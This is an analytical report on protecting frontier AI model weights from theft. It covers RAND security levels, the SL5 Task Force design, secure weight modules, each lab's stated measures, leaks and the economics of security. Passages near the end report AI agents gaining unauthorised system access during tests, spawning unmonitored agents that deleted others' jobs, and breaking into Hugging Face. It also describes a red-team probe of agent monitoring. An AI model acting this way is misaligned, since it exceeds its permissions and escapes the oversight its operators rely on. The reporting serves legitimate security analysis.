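The government's directive on SCIFs, ICD 705, sets detailed requirements. Walls, floor and ceiling have to form a barrier without gaps, including around pipes and air ducts. Guards have to respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is lying in the open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers.

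In *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart (2025) argued that labs could not simply adopt the government's system. Clearances take too long, and strict compartments would make research too slow. Moving everyone to a guarded site near a data centre in the desert would also be hard, because the engineers don't want to live there. She would rather let in anyone who wants to work for the American side and can pass a new kind of vetting.

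The largest difference between model weights and Top Secret documents is how they are used. Very few people need to see a Top Secret document, whereas a lab earns its money by letting millions of strangers exchange data with the machines that hold its weights. RAND found a closer comparison in root certificate authorities, the organisations whose secret keys ultimately let browsers recognise genuine websites. Those keys support a service for billions of people but stay inside special hardware that uses them without revealing them.

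Agencies that have all these rules have still lost secrets. In 2016 a CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, copied the agency's hacking tools from an isolated network inside a secure building. In its own review, the CIA estimated that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is about 24 times the size of Kimi K3's weights. The agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks started publishing the files almost a year later, and it acknowledged in the review that it might never have noticed if a foreign state had obtained the files and kept them private.

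The review also found that the CIA had not followed its own principles on that network. Employees shared administrator passwords, most of the tools were not compartmentalized, and there were no effective controls on removable drives. The unit had put building new tools ahead of protecting them. The case suggests that even a spy agency finds these principles hard to follow when they get in the way of the work, and an AI lab racing its competitors would be under at least as much pressure to neglect them. We can learn little from it about how well the principles work when people follow them.

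Other breaches got past rules that people did follow. Ana Montes, a Pentagon intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba until 2001, mostly memorised documents at work and typed them up at home. No search at the door would have caught her, but nobody could memorise terabytes of weights. In 2008 a worm called Agent.btz spread to the US military's classified networks, apparently from an infected USB stick.

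### The SL5 Task Force's design

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 with security staff from the labs, former officials and data centre companies. It wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The urgency is understandable because, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5, unless something changes.

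The design places one protected area inside another. All the equipment is in "Red Zones", rooms built to SCIF standards, with no wireless devices, and no windows except where safety rules require them. The computers in these rooms form a network with no outside connection. The network can include several sites, but traffic between them has to pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a flaw.

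The most sensitive models run only in "Weight Enclaves" inside that network. Metal shielding around the racks cuts escaping radio signals to a ten-billionth of their power. Only code that the lab has tested and signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may run commands there interactively. Researchers do their everyday programming in the wider network. Experiments that AI models design and run also take place there, in confined environments.

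The lab has to hold all incoming data in a separate staging area and screen it, because an attacker could hide something in training data that sabotages the model later. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best current screening doesn't work well enough against sophisticated attackers, but they still require it, along with research into better methods.

Employees fall into five tiers. Everyone fills in a private version of the form the government uses for clearances, and people in the top two tiers also have interviews. Only those in the top tier may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The lab vets the top tier again every 13 months, compared with every six months on RAND's list for SL3, although the draft adds intensive monitoring in between.

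Two of the open questions are about whether a private company can guard weights this way. The draft describes its vetting as the strongest a private company can feasibly manage, but leaves open whether that is enough to stop a state. And while the government's own officials accredit SCIFs, the lab's chief security officer would certify that the lab's buildings meet the standard, which gives the lab an obvious reason to be lenient.

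The design also doesn't solve how to serve customers. It is meant mainly for a lab whose models do most of their valuable work internally, as AI researchers, and the public can't reach anything in the protected network. In her talk, Thiergart left open whether a lab could keep answering users' questions at SL5. A lab could compromise by keeping its best model inside the network and selling access to a weaker one under lighter protection. It would then earn nothing directly from its best model, which might be hard to accept while competitors were selling theirs.

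MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. The mock centres should show more clearly than the draft how much of the design is practical.

### A module that holds the weights

Banks and certificate authorities keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign or decrypt data on request without revealing the key. RAND proposed a version for AI, and Gekker and colleagues developed the idea in more detail, calling it a "secure weight module". Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav helped to write both papers, so the second is not an independent endorsement.

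The module would store the weights and do all the computing with them. Its only commands would be for taking in questions and returning answers. It would have no operating system, because an attacker could exploit any extra software. The chip would keep the weights in one part of its memory and the questions and answers in another, with fixed connections between them that could not carry the weights out. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected, and the enclosure would erase the contents if it detected an attempt to open it.

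Such a module could let a lab run a public service with something like SL5 security, since even the lab's own engineers could not read the weights. It could also let a customer run a closed model in its own building. But it would be much harder to build than the devices banks use, which contain fairly simple chips. It would need the power of a full AI chip, and the security features should slow it by no more than about 10%. AI chips also get very hot, and according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), an enclosure has to release that heat without giving an attacker access.

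Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that tamper resistance that could stop a state would take 18 months to four years to develop. They think the complete module is several years away.

Cryptographers have spent decades working out which operations a module can perform without revealing its key, but nobody has done the same for a language model, whose answers always reveal something about its weights. The module might therefore have to limit its output or add a little noise to it, and a rival could still distil the model from its ordinary answers.

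The simplest version of the module would accept the weights once and never change them. That would be safer, but the lab could not fine-tune a model inside it. RAND wanted its module to allow fine-tuning under tight restrictions, which would make it more useful but give attackers more ways to attack it. Until someone builds such a module, fine-tuning at SL5 has to take place in an isolated network.

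### Fine-tuning a model on a Tuesday

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune her lab's best model, which is the size of Kimi K3, on 20,000 medical questions with good answers. The training takes three hours, and the first attempt crashes.

At SL1, her day might go like this:

1. She logs in with a password and a code from her phone. Her role as a researcher gives her access to the weights.
2. She copies the file to a research server and installs a tool that a colleague recommended.
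3. She starts the training with her own script. When it crashes, she loads the weights into a debugger, finds the mistake and starts again.
4. By late afternoon she has a new version of the model. She leaves both versions on the server in case she needs them on Wednesday.

A log shows that an employee's account opened the weights file, but nobody else had to approve the access. If she were a thief, or an intruder had taken over her account, the weights could have been copied out of the lab in about 20 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection.

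At SL3, she can probably still finish on the same day:

1. She has passed her latest six-monthly screening, and her permission to use the fine-tuning service hasn't expired.
2. She logs in with a hardware key and uploads her examples. The service trains the model on a dedicated machine and shows her how the training is going.
3. When it crashes, she gets an error report but can't look at the weights. She finds a badly formatted example in her data, corrects it and restarts.
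4. The new version stays in central storage, and she tests it by asking it questions.

She would have more trouble trying a new formula for measuring the model's errors. A second person would have to approve the change to the service, and the security team would have to check that nobody could use it to extract the weights. That could easily take until Thursday. If she is allowed to use the output-limited server, she can try the formula on it straight away. That server can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, so stealing the weights from it would take about 400 years.

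At SL5, under RAND's list and the Task Force's draft, Tuesday is only one day in a much longer process:

1. Long before, the lab vets her and decides whether she may enter the Red Zone by herself or needs an escort.
2. The week before, she submits her examples for screening. She writes her script in the wider network, and other staff test and sign it.
3. On Tuesday morning she leaves her phone and laptop outside and goes in through a pair of interlocking doors. A second authorised person has to be in the room with her.
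4. Two people approve the run, at least one of whom is in the top tier. The script starts inside the Weight Enclave.
5. It crashes, and a short error report comes out. She can't correct the script on the spot, because any new code needs testing and signing first.
6. She goes home without a new model. When a later run succeeds, the new version stays in the enclave, and several people have to approve any results she wants to take out of the isolated network.

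She would need at least one accomplice in the top tier, and probably another among the people who test and sign code, to steal the weights here. She would still have to get past the physical limit on output. The lab would have to wait for the secure modules before offering the new version to the public at the same level of security.

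## What the labs do now and what outsiders can check

A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic in late 2026 probably works under rules close to the SL3 version of that Tuesday. The evidence for this isn't very good, because most of it comes from the labs, which have commercial reasons to look secure and security reasons to leave out details. Many of their documents also describe what a lab will do once a model becomes dangerous enough, not what it does today.

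### Anthropic

Anthropic publishes more than its competitors about how it protects its weights. In May 2025 it introduced protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's levels depend on how dangerous the model is, whereas RAND's similarly named SL3 refers to which attackers the lab can stop. Anthropic said the ASL-3 security measures protect weights against "non-state threat actors", and it expected the first version to need fixing. Its policy at the time did not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company, or by about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

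The package did not cover every model. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company was still running Claude Sonnet 4 with less extensive protections because it considered that model less dangerous.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that guides security specialists through the 186-page report, explains that Anthropic's protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, corporate spies and hacktivists (hackers with a political cause), but not sophisticated insiders or states that string together new zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can stop those attackers. This claim makes Anthropic's own weakness look normal, but outside estimates agree with it.

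RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs, so whether Anthropic's target falls short of it depends on what Anthropic means by a "sophisticated" insider. The term presumably excludes an engineer who copies a file on impulse, but it might include one who has spent a year learning how the monitoring works.

Anthropic runs its models in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which develop their own AI models. To keep its promise to stop corporate spies, Anthropic therefore needs protection against any dishonest employee of these companies who can physically reach the machines.

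The August report lists ten measures:

- limits on outgoing data
- approval by two people for access to the weights
- a list of approved programs, with all others blocked
- hardware security keys
- access only from authorised devices
- restrictions on where cloud storage can be
- a new login every hour for powerful cloud accounts
- separate networks for different systems
- central monitoring for unusual activity
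- rejection of powerful commands from unapproved locations

Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but blacked them out in the public version and didn't say which six. A reader can't tell whether the two-person rule, for example, has no exceptions or several large ones.

The measures belong to different RAND levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 policy essay, points out that blocking unapproved programs is an SL4 measure. It also counts the limits on outgoing data as progress towards SL4, although Anthropic enforces them in its network and SL4 calls for hardware that can't exceed the limit. The hourly login seems lax compared with SL2, which makes employees use their security key again after about a minute when they open the weights. But the two rules may cover different accounts, so the hourly login doesn't necessarily fall short of SL2.

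In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two main reasons. The company's new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using so many AI agents that traditional access controls and monitoring couldn't keep up. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

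The effort reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Both changes are useful, but the second presumably means that some clusters could send data out more freely for most of the first year of ASL-3. Anthropic gives no figures for the accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much the cut reduces the risk from a dishonest employee.

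Since February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has separated what the company will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the recommendations for the industry name RAND's SL4 and cover insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic is therefore recommending a level that it has not reached. According to Zvi's commentary on the August risk report, version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, kept this separation.

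Anthropic keeps its more specific plans in a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. In May 2026 the roadmap included "moonshot" research projects, which Anthropic (2026) justified by saying that the world's best-resourced attackers might one day target it. In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres, since it is building its own. It also reported that it had built an automated system to attack its own defences, finishing before the January 2027 deadline. The roadmap is more useful than a general promise because outsiders can see whether the company met its dates, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has met a goal.

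Anthropic's filing with the SEC mentions the applicants with false identities, but tells us little about how well the company would keep them out.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's main policy is its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs several layers of security, restricted access and regular checks by outside auditors. The framework doesn't specify which attackers these measures should stop, and it doesn't use RAND's security levels. OpenAI had not written a security standard for Critical models, and it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had.

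*Closing the AI Security Gap* praises the framework for requiring extra protection during development when a model has reached Critical or OpenAI expects it to, even if the company never releases it. But the essay finds little detail about the extra measures or their timing. It also points out that OpenAI may never evaluate some internal models, such as versions with safeguards removed for research, and so could miss one that needs more protection.

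OpenAI has described its security measures only in general terms. In June 2025 it listed access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and a team for insider risks. A month later the Financial Times reported that the company had put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, kept some of its technology on offline computers and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them. If that is accurate, OpenAI blocked outgoing traffic by default before Anthropic did.

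Constantin summarises a November 2026 Financial Times account of OpenAI's offices. Turnstiles and "tented spaces" close off certain areas, and private and public meeting rooms are in separate zones with different access rules. In 2025 the newspaper had used "information tenting" for OpenAI's practice of telling only a project's own staff about it, so the tented spaces are presumably where those people work. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Both labs have also hired former intelligence staff.

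Most of these office measures protect conversations and documents, which Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 were more urgent to protect than weights. The measures are a clear change from the company he described, where people could supposedly read secrets through the windows, but they are weaker against employees who already have a pass, as the alleged bugging of an executive conference room in September suggests.

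### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind has replaced its own five levels of protection with RAND's. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends SL2 for models that could significantly help someone carry out a major cyberattack or build a weapon of mass destruction. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Google DeepMind says the levels refer to RAND's general principles, not the specific measures RAND lists, so it can decide what each level requires.

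SL2 seems low for a model that could help build such weapons, because it isn't meant to stop insiders. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 for a similar danger and aimed to stop organised criminals. Google may well have stronger security than it recommends, since a senior DeepMind employee said in 2024 that the company already had some of RAND's SL3 measures. But the framework doesn't state Google's current security level.

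In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025, Microsoft promises to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders. This is close to RAND's definition of SL3. For critical-risk models, Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on outgoing data, but says the field has more work to do first.

Microsoft's security also matters to the other labs whose models run in its data centres. In 2023, Chinese hackers got into the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud, and the US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated. Its public 2024 report, which wasn't about AI, concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. Microsoft has since announced large changes, so the finding may no longer hold.

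xAI's framework from August 2025 makes the boldest claim in the fewest words. It says that the company's security is sufficient to prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor", which would be roughly SL3 or better. It gives almost no information about how, so there is little reason to believe the claim or to reject it.

Meta's framework from February 2025 would restrict a high-risk model to a core research team and protect it against hacking. For the most dangerous models, Meta promises protection as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The framework doesn't specify which attackers it should protect against, and the second condition would let Meta decide that a necessary measure costs too much. Meta had less need to guard the weights of its Llama models because it published them. Its newer work seems to be more secret. Constantin reports that the Superintelligence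 Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

| Lab | Attackers it says it can stop, or plans to | What it excludes or leaves open | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders, and states using new zero-days | At or just below SL3, according to the Financial Times's sources |
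| OpenAI | None named | Security standard for Critical models | At or just below SL3, according to the same sources |
| Google DeepMind | Depends on the model's abilities | Its current level | Recommends SL2 to SL4 |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Full requirements for critical-risk models | Wording close to SL3 |
| xAI | Motivated non-state actors | States | Wording close to SL3 |
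| Meta | None named | Measures it finds impracticable | None stated |

No lab in the table claims to be able to stop a state that makes its weights a priority.

### Estimates of the labs' level

People who know the labs well have put them near SL3 for some time. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, gave a talk in February 2024 titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. His "informed guess" was that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. He said Anthropic's security team had grown from two people working part-time in 2022 to a few dozen by the time of the talk.

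In May 2025 Thiergart thought that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few might be starting on some SL4 measures, and that others were much further behind. She also said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own hardware and laptops. That breaks a basic rule of SL2, so at least some labs were probably below SL2 in that respect. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the labs' security at roughly SL3.

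The latest estimate comes from a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, which Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Two people familiar with security reviews told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at that level. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) gives a similar account.

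Anthropic disputed the description, saying RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report independently. Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because an outsider can read policies and interview staff but can't easily find out how many people can open the weights or whether an alarm works. But the objection mainly concerns whether Anthropic is slightly above or below SL3. In its own August report, the company says it can't stop the most capable state attackers.

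These four estimates agree, but they aren't independent. Ladish said that talking to two of the RAND report's authors had influenced him a lot, and Thiergart's task force includes security staff from the labs. If the same few dozen people have been exchanging impressions, the estimates could all be wrong in the same direction.

Going by the estimates, the labs have improved by about half a security level since early 2024. That figure understates their work, because they have also had to protect much larger companies with more data centres and thousands of AI agents. The weights may still be less safe than the estimates suggest, because RAND wrote its SL3 list before criminal gangs could use AI models to find zero-days.

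Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. According to the guide to its August report, the company is adding computers from several providers, some less secure than others, and its models are improving faster than its defences. Efforts to stop distillation could also make theft more attractive, because a rival that can no longer buy enough of Claude's answers to train on has more reason to steal the weights.

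### What outsiders have tested

No outside body appears to have published a test of how well a frontier lab protects its weights, but several organisations have checked related things.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates from auditors, but these audits don't include an attempt to steal the model weights.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had better access. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February risk report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. But the review was about whether AI could speed up research dangerously, and the chapter on weight security was outside its scope.

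A METR researcher also spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to get around the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. According to the guide to the August report, the researcher found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. This is probably the closest any published test has come to testing weight security, because an agent that wanted to copy the weights would have to avoid the same monitoring. A human thief would face different obstacles.

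Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has had the power to request an outside review of any risk report since April 2026, according to Anthropic's policy history. Zvi notes that the trust did not use this power for the August report and thinks it should next time.

Three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, carried out a less formal test in September 2026. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how they broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) says they reached OpenAI's private code and that the attack was part of security testing.

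This was a fairly weak attacker by RAND's measure, with far fewer people than the ten professionals of an OC3 operation. The break-in doesn't show that the attacker could have reached OpenAI's weights, because a lab at SL3 keeps its weights on separate machines with much stricter access. It is more worrying for the secrecy of the company's methods, because code often contains the kind of know-how that Aschenbrenner wanted labs to protect. A spy who copied the code would have had no reason to report the flaw.

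Outsiders can learn little about the labs' security from independent scorecards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade the labs' safety. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. It relied on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and none of the six areas it graded was information security. A lab with weak security could therefore get a good grade for publishing a clear policy.

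Outsiders are left with the labs' reports about themselves, which can be wrong even when the lab is honest. Anthropic found an example in the other half of its ASL-3 package, the filters that are supposed to stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on traffic from about 50,000 contractors who rated the model's answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so the monitoring showed no problem.

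Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in the conversations it still had, and it deserves credit for publishing the mistake. But part of an important safeguard had not been working for most of a year, and Anthropic had believed that it was. A limit on outgoing data or a two-person rule could fail in the same way, and an outside tester would be more likely than the lab to notice.

Labs have a good reason not to publish the details of such tests, since a list of weaknesses would help a thief. They could still let the tester publish the date of the test, the systems it covered, the class of attacker it imitated and whether the tester reached the weights.

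### The leaks on record

Two leaks of important models are well known. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them. In January 2024 a model called "Miqu" appeared online. The French company Mistral confirmed that Miqu was an early version of one of its models, and blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a customer that had early access.

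In both cases someone passed on a file that the company had deliberately given to outsiders. Nobody had to break into Meta or Mistral, so the leaks are weak evidence about whether a hacker could. They do support RAND's warning about copies outside the main system.

Hackers have stolen weights from at least one smaller company. In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells software for writing stories and generating images, and its image models soon spread online. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so it presumably covered only the most capable models.

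Several incidents in 2026 came close enough to be worth comparing:

- In March, mistakes at Anthropic exposed information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model and, separately, the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.
- In April, Anthropic learned that contractors at its data-labelling vendors had used a flaw to get a key to its models. They could send questions to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out, and says that nobody reached the weights.
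- In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and reached datasets and credentials.
- In September, Hacktron reached OpenAI's private code, and an employee allegedly recorded meetings at the company.

In the April case, the contractors could use one of the most capable models in the world, but only until Anthropic noticed, which illustrates the difference between using a model and having its weights.

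In these incidents, outsiders and employees obtained code, conversations and temporary access at the two labs that publish the most about their security. None was a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Other labs may have had just as many incidents and said less about them.

### What the lack of confirmed thefts shows

Whether silence is reassuring depends on how likely a theft would have been to become public. Suppose that before looking at the record, someone thinks there is a probability *p* that a theft has happened. If a theft would have become public by now with probability *d*, then after hearing nothing they should lower their estimate to

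*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The starting estimates below are only examples.

| Chance that a theft would be public by now | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 10% | 47% | 18% |

For criminals and hacktivists, the top row is probably closer to the truth. They usually want money or attention, so they would try to sell the model, demand a ransom or publish it. Lapsus$, the group that broke into Okta, boasted about its victims online. No one has announced such a theft, which is fairly good evidence that criminals have not stolen a leading closed model. This is consistent with the labs being near SL3, but also with few criminals having tried.

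An intelligence service is probably closer to the bottom row, since it would keep the theft secret and use the model on its own computers. State hackers can also stay hidden for years. In February 2024 American agencies said that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept its access to some organisations for at least five years, much longer than most frontier models have existed. As a rough check on how much the public misses, Ladish mentions that most of the targets listed in leaked NSA documents never appear in public reports of hacking.

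The labs don't always notice incidents even when nobody is trying hard to hide them. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to a letter to the company from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest case had gone undetected for about three months. Two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began the review that found the case.

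In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent a task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring. The company found out because one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. A thief copying files from the same cluster would not have caused that disruption. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have blocked those agents, but its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on such clusters.

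The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported are also indirect evidence that the Chinese companies behind them did not have the weights of the models they were querying. A company that already had Claude's weights could have run the model itself, without fake accounts, limits or hidden reasoning. The campaigns are weaker evidence about the Chinese government, which might not share a stolen model with companies that would be likely to reveal the theft by using it.

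### Checking the forecast

Aschenbrenner expected key breakthroughs to leak to the Chinese government by June 2026, but no public evidence confirms that they did. The lack of weight thefts doesn't refute his forecast, because it was about methods rather than weights.

The known cases are a poor match for the forecast that a breakthrough would leak to a government. Linwei Ding took Google's chip and data centre files before the forecast was made. The alleged recordings at OpenAI came after the forecast period ended, and the accusations involve Saudi Arabia. The distillation campaigns partly overlap with the period and did benefit Chinese companies, but those companies posed as customers to obtain a model's answers and reasoning.

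Reinforcement learning was one of the techniques Aschenbrenner wanted labs to keep secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did much the same thing, and published a paper on how it had trained the model.

So a Chinese company had a working version of a key method well ahead of his schedule. But the public evidence doesn't point to espionage. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1, and he had little reason to flatter a competitor. He might not have known about a leak, but DeepSeek's researchers at least understood the method well enough to explain it in their paper.

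Aschenbrenner was right to expect that China would soon have the methods, but probably wrong about how much that would depend on theft. Keeping the idea secret would probably have gained the American labs less time than he thought.

Harris and Harris believed in April 2025 that China had already penetrated all the frontier labs. If they were right, the forecast came true early, but nobody outside a few governments can prove it. It is fairest to count the forecast as unresolved, not as a success, even for people who thought the labs were leaking in 2024.

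Later evidence could still reveal a theft. Ding's first upload became public about 22 months later, when prosecutors announced the charges. If a theft in June 2026 took as long to become public, it would come out around April 2028.

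## What stronger security costs and who could require it

No frontier lab claims it could stop a state that made stealing its weights a top priority. One reason is that some of the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet. Another is that the lab would pay for the protection, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

### Who pays and who gets hurt

Suppose a security programme costs *C* and reduces the chance of a theft by *d*. A theft would cost the lab *L* and everyone else *E*. The programme pays off for the lab if *dL* > *C*, but it pays off for society as a whole if *d*(*L* + *E*) > *C*.

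Suppose a security programme costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. If a theft would cost the lab $2 billion and others $20 billion, the programme saves the lab $400 million on average and society as a whole $4.4 billion. A lab that cares only about its own profits would turn it down. These figures are invented, but the lab's reasoning would be the same whenever *E* is large.

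The difference is probably greatest for theft by an intelligence service. A criminal who publishes a lab's best model could destroy much of the lab's business, but a state that runs its copy in secret takes hardly any of the lab's customers. This fits Ladish's view that commercial incentives might get labs to SL3, and a few perhaps to SL4, but not to SL5 (*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*).

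Labs have even less incentive to strengthen security when doing so slows their research. A lab that slows its research by 10% falls about five weeks further behind an equally good competitor each year. If the competitor has poor security, a spy can steal a similar model there, so the first lab's security does little to protect the public.

One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders understood the risk and didn't care. He guessed that they expected little more than a mild penalty from the government for bad security, but expected to lose their power if they fell behind. He admitted that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

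### The 10% slowdown

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. He imagines security measures that would slow an American lab by 10%. A lab that adopted them alone would lose ground, but if every lab adopted them, none would fall behind the others. America would keep 90% of its speed instead of losing its whole advantage to theft.

A simple model shows what this argument needs. Say American labs make 12 months of progress a year at full speed, and Chinese labs make a fraction *r* of that without stealing anything. Theft then closes a fraction *λ* of the gap that opens up. The American lead grows by 12(1 − *r*)(1 − *λ*) months a year. If security stops all theft but slows the American labs by a fraction *s*, the lead grows by 12(1 − *s* − *r*) months instead. Security therefore increases the lead only if

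*λ* > *s* / (1 − *r*)

The table uses Aschenbrenner's 10% for *s*.

| Chinese labs' speed without theft | Lead gained per year with security | Without it, if theft closes half the gap | Without it, if theft closes the whole gap | Share of the gap theft must close for security to pay off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of American speed | 4.8 months | 3 months | 0 | over 20% |
| 80% | 1.2 months | 1.2 months | 0 | over 50% |
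| 90% | 0 | 0.6 months | 0 | never pays off |
| 95% | 0.6 months lost | 0.3 months | 0 | never pays off |

Aschenbrenner assumed that American labs were far faster and that China would instantly steal everything. If so, he is clearly right that stronger security is worth a 10% slowdown. The conclusion fails if Chinese labs can nearly keep up by themselves or if they steal little. It can also fail if security slows American labs by much more than 10%. With a 40% slowdown, security would be justified only if theft would otherwise close more than 80% of the gap, even if Chinese labs worked at half the American labs' original speed.

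Security measures that stop only some theft can also make the American lead grow more slowly. If Chinese labs work at 80% of American speed, theft closes half the gap, and the new measures stop only half of that theft, then the lead grows by 0.9 months a year with the measures, compared with 1.2 months without them.

The best open models, most of which are Chinese, trail the leading closed ones by less than a year. If that gap stays about the same, Chinese labs are progressing roughly as fast as American ones, but this doesn't show how much of their progress comes from theft, distillation or their own research. DeepSeek's quick and well-explained version of OpenAI's reasoning method suggests that much of it comes from their own research. The 10% argument therefore looks weaker for training methods than it did in 2024. It is still strong for the weights of a model that can do AI research,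 because stealing those could close the whole gap at once. The argument also leaves out any lead that America already has, which would be another reason to prevent theft.

Aschenbrenner had two more replies to people who worry about slowing down. He expected the government to demand a crackdown eventually, and thought that tightening security gradually would be much less painful for labs than starting from nothing. He also argued that a lead of one or two years would leave enough time to make a superintelligent model safe, but one or two months would not. The second reply depends on the same assumptions as his original argument, because a slowdown that prevents little theft also shortens the lead.

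### Time and money

Nobody seems to have published a full budget for SL4 or SL5. The available estimates come from a few experts and one planning group.

| What it covers | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SL4 | At least 18 months to two years, and a massive investment | A security expert whom Harris and Harris interviewed |
| Research and development for SL5 | Up to five years | Ladish in February 2024, citing RAND |
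| Cost of SL5 | About a third of an AI company's budget | Ladish's guess |
| Readiness to switch to SL5 | 2028 or 2029 | The SL5 Task Force's goal |
| Hardware that resists tampering by a state | 18 months to four years | Estimates that Gekker and colleagues cite |

Ladish's cost estimate, which he said wasn't well calibrated, would come to about $3.3 billion for a lab that spends $10 billion a year. Security staff would account for little of this, because RAND's SL4 team of about 100 people would cost $100 million a year even at $1 million each. Most of the money would have to go on new buildings, special hardware and less efficient use of computers. The lab would also waste roughly $1 billion a year if strict rules made its work 10% slower.

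Five years from Ladish's talk is early 2029, about when the SL5 Task Force wants labs to be ready. But that assumes the work started in 2024. AI agents can now help to write secure software and find flaws in it, which may shorten part of the work. They can do less to speed up manufacturing a new chip or building a data centre.

### Whether safety research would suffer

Much AI safety research involves retraining the most capable models, studying their internals and trying to make them misbehave. This work needs many people with broad access who can test ideas quickly, and strict security limits the number of people, their access and their speed. Researchers who study a model's internals often need to read its weights directly, which SL3 already forbids in most cases.

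Stronger security could slow safety research more than other research. Finding out whether the strongest model deceives its users requires studying that model, whereas researchers can use small models to test many ideas for making training more efficient. Researchers outside the lab would probably lose the most, since they are the easiest to exclude.

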